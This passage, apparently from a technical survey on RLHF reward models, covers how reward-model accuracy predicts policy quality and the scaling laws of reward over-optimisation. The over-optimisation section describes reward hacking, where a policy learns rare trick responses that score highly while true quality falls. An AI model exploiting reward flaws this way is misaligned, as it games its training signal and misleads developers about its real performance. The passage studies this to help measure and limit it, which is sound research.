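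Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, except in some cases where the reward model came from a different base model than the policy. A low benchmark score was a rough sign of a poor policy, but above a certain level a higher score made little difference. The mismatched cases did much worse, often even with a top benchmark score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a negative correlation between the original RewardBench score and the results of reinforcement learning among top models.

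A newer explanation is that some errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that an error can even speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes the best response to a prompt 1% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 50%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. If each response has its own parameter, training raises that parameter at a rate equal to

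probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward is about −0.10, so the rate is 0.44 for the mediocre response and 0.011 for the best one. The policy first shifts towards the mediocre response, then improves very slowly because it now hardly ever writes the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 has a disagreement error of 1/6, because it creates a tie in one of the three pairs. Yet under this model only the best response's parameter rises, so the policy shifts towards that response from the start.

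Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a mistake if every rejected response scores below the average of the policy's own responses, since training will usually make such responses rarer. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The true reward here also came from another reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how well either measure predicts human opinion.

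### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed *over-optimisation*, where training keeps raising the reward model's scores while the true reward falls. Pair accuracy can easily fail to reveal the cause, because training favours high-scoring responses that are rare in the comparisons.

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but contains a trick that earns it the highest score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so it lowers pair accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. Training with a penalty can produce them even more often. If the tricky responses score 10 points above all others and β is 1, the ideal policy writes them 96% of the time. If they score only 4 points higher, it writes them 5% of the time.

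Ordinary noise causes a milder problem. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Picking responses with high scores then partly means picking lucky noise. Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how much of the apparent gain is real for a given pair accuracy a, but there is an exact formula:

real share = sin²(π(a − ½)).

About 10% of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. In this model, the true reward never falls as the scores rise, so such noise can't explain over-optimisation by itself. Wen and colleagues found that among reward models with similar accuracy, the true reward hardly fell for some and clearly fell for others.

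The standard experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring a decline with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the score the gold model gave its responses.

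The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to each curve, and β is not the penalty weight. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 at d = 2, or roughly best-of-150, and returns to zero at d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

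Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Their formula also suggests how much collecting new comparisons could help. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain for reinforcement learning increases by βd log k. They did not test this prediction. The gold standard also leaves out the error that arises because people sometimes choose responses that only appear to be what they want.

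Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 as the judge and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates well. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the average gain is at most

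σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The first limit arises because the best of n normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log n) above average when n is large. Best-of-n has a KL divergence K of about log n, so the gain grows like √(2K). The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data give no information about any others. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is log(2pM) ≈ 8.7, so allowing a larger KL divergence can't raise the bound. Doubling the comparisons raises the bound by only about 4%.

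Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model they trained, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The returns clearly diminish, but for this model the first two formulas fit too similarly to tell which is better. When the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation. These errors were independent, unlike a bias that many human judges share.
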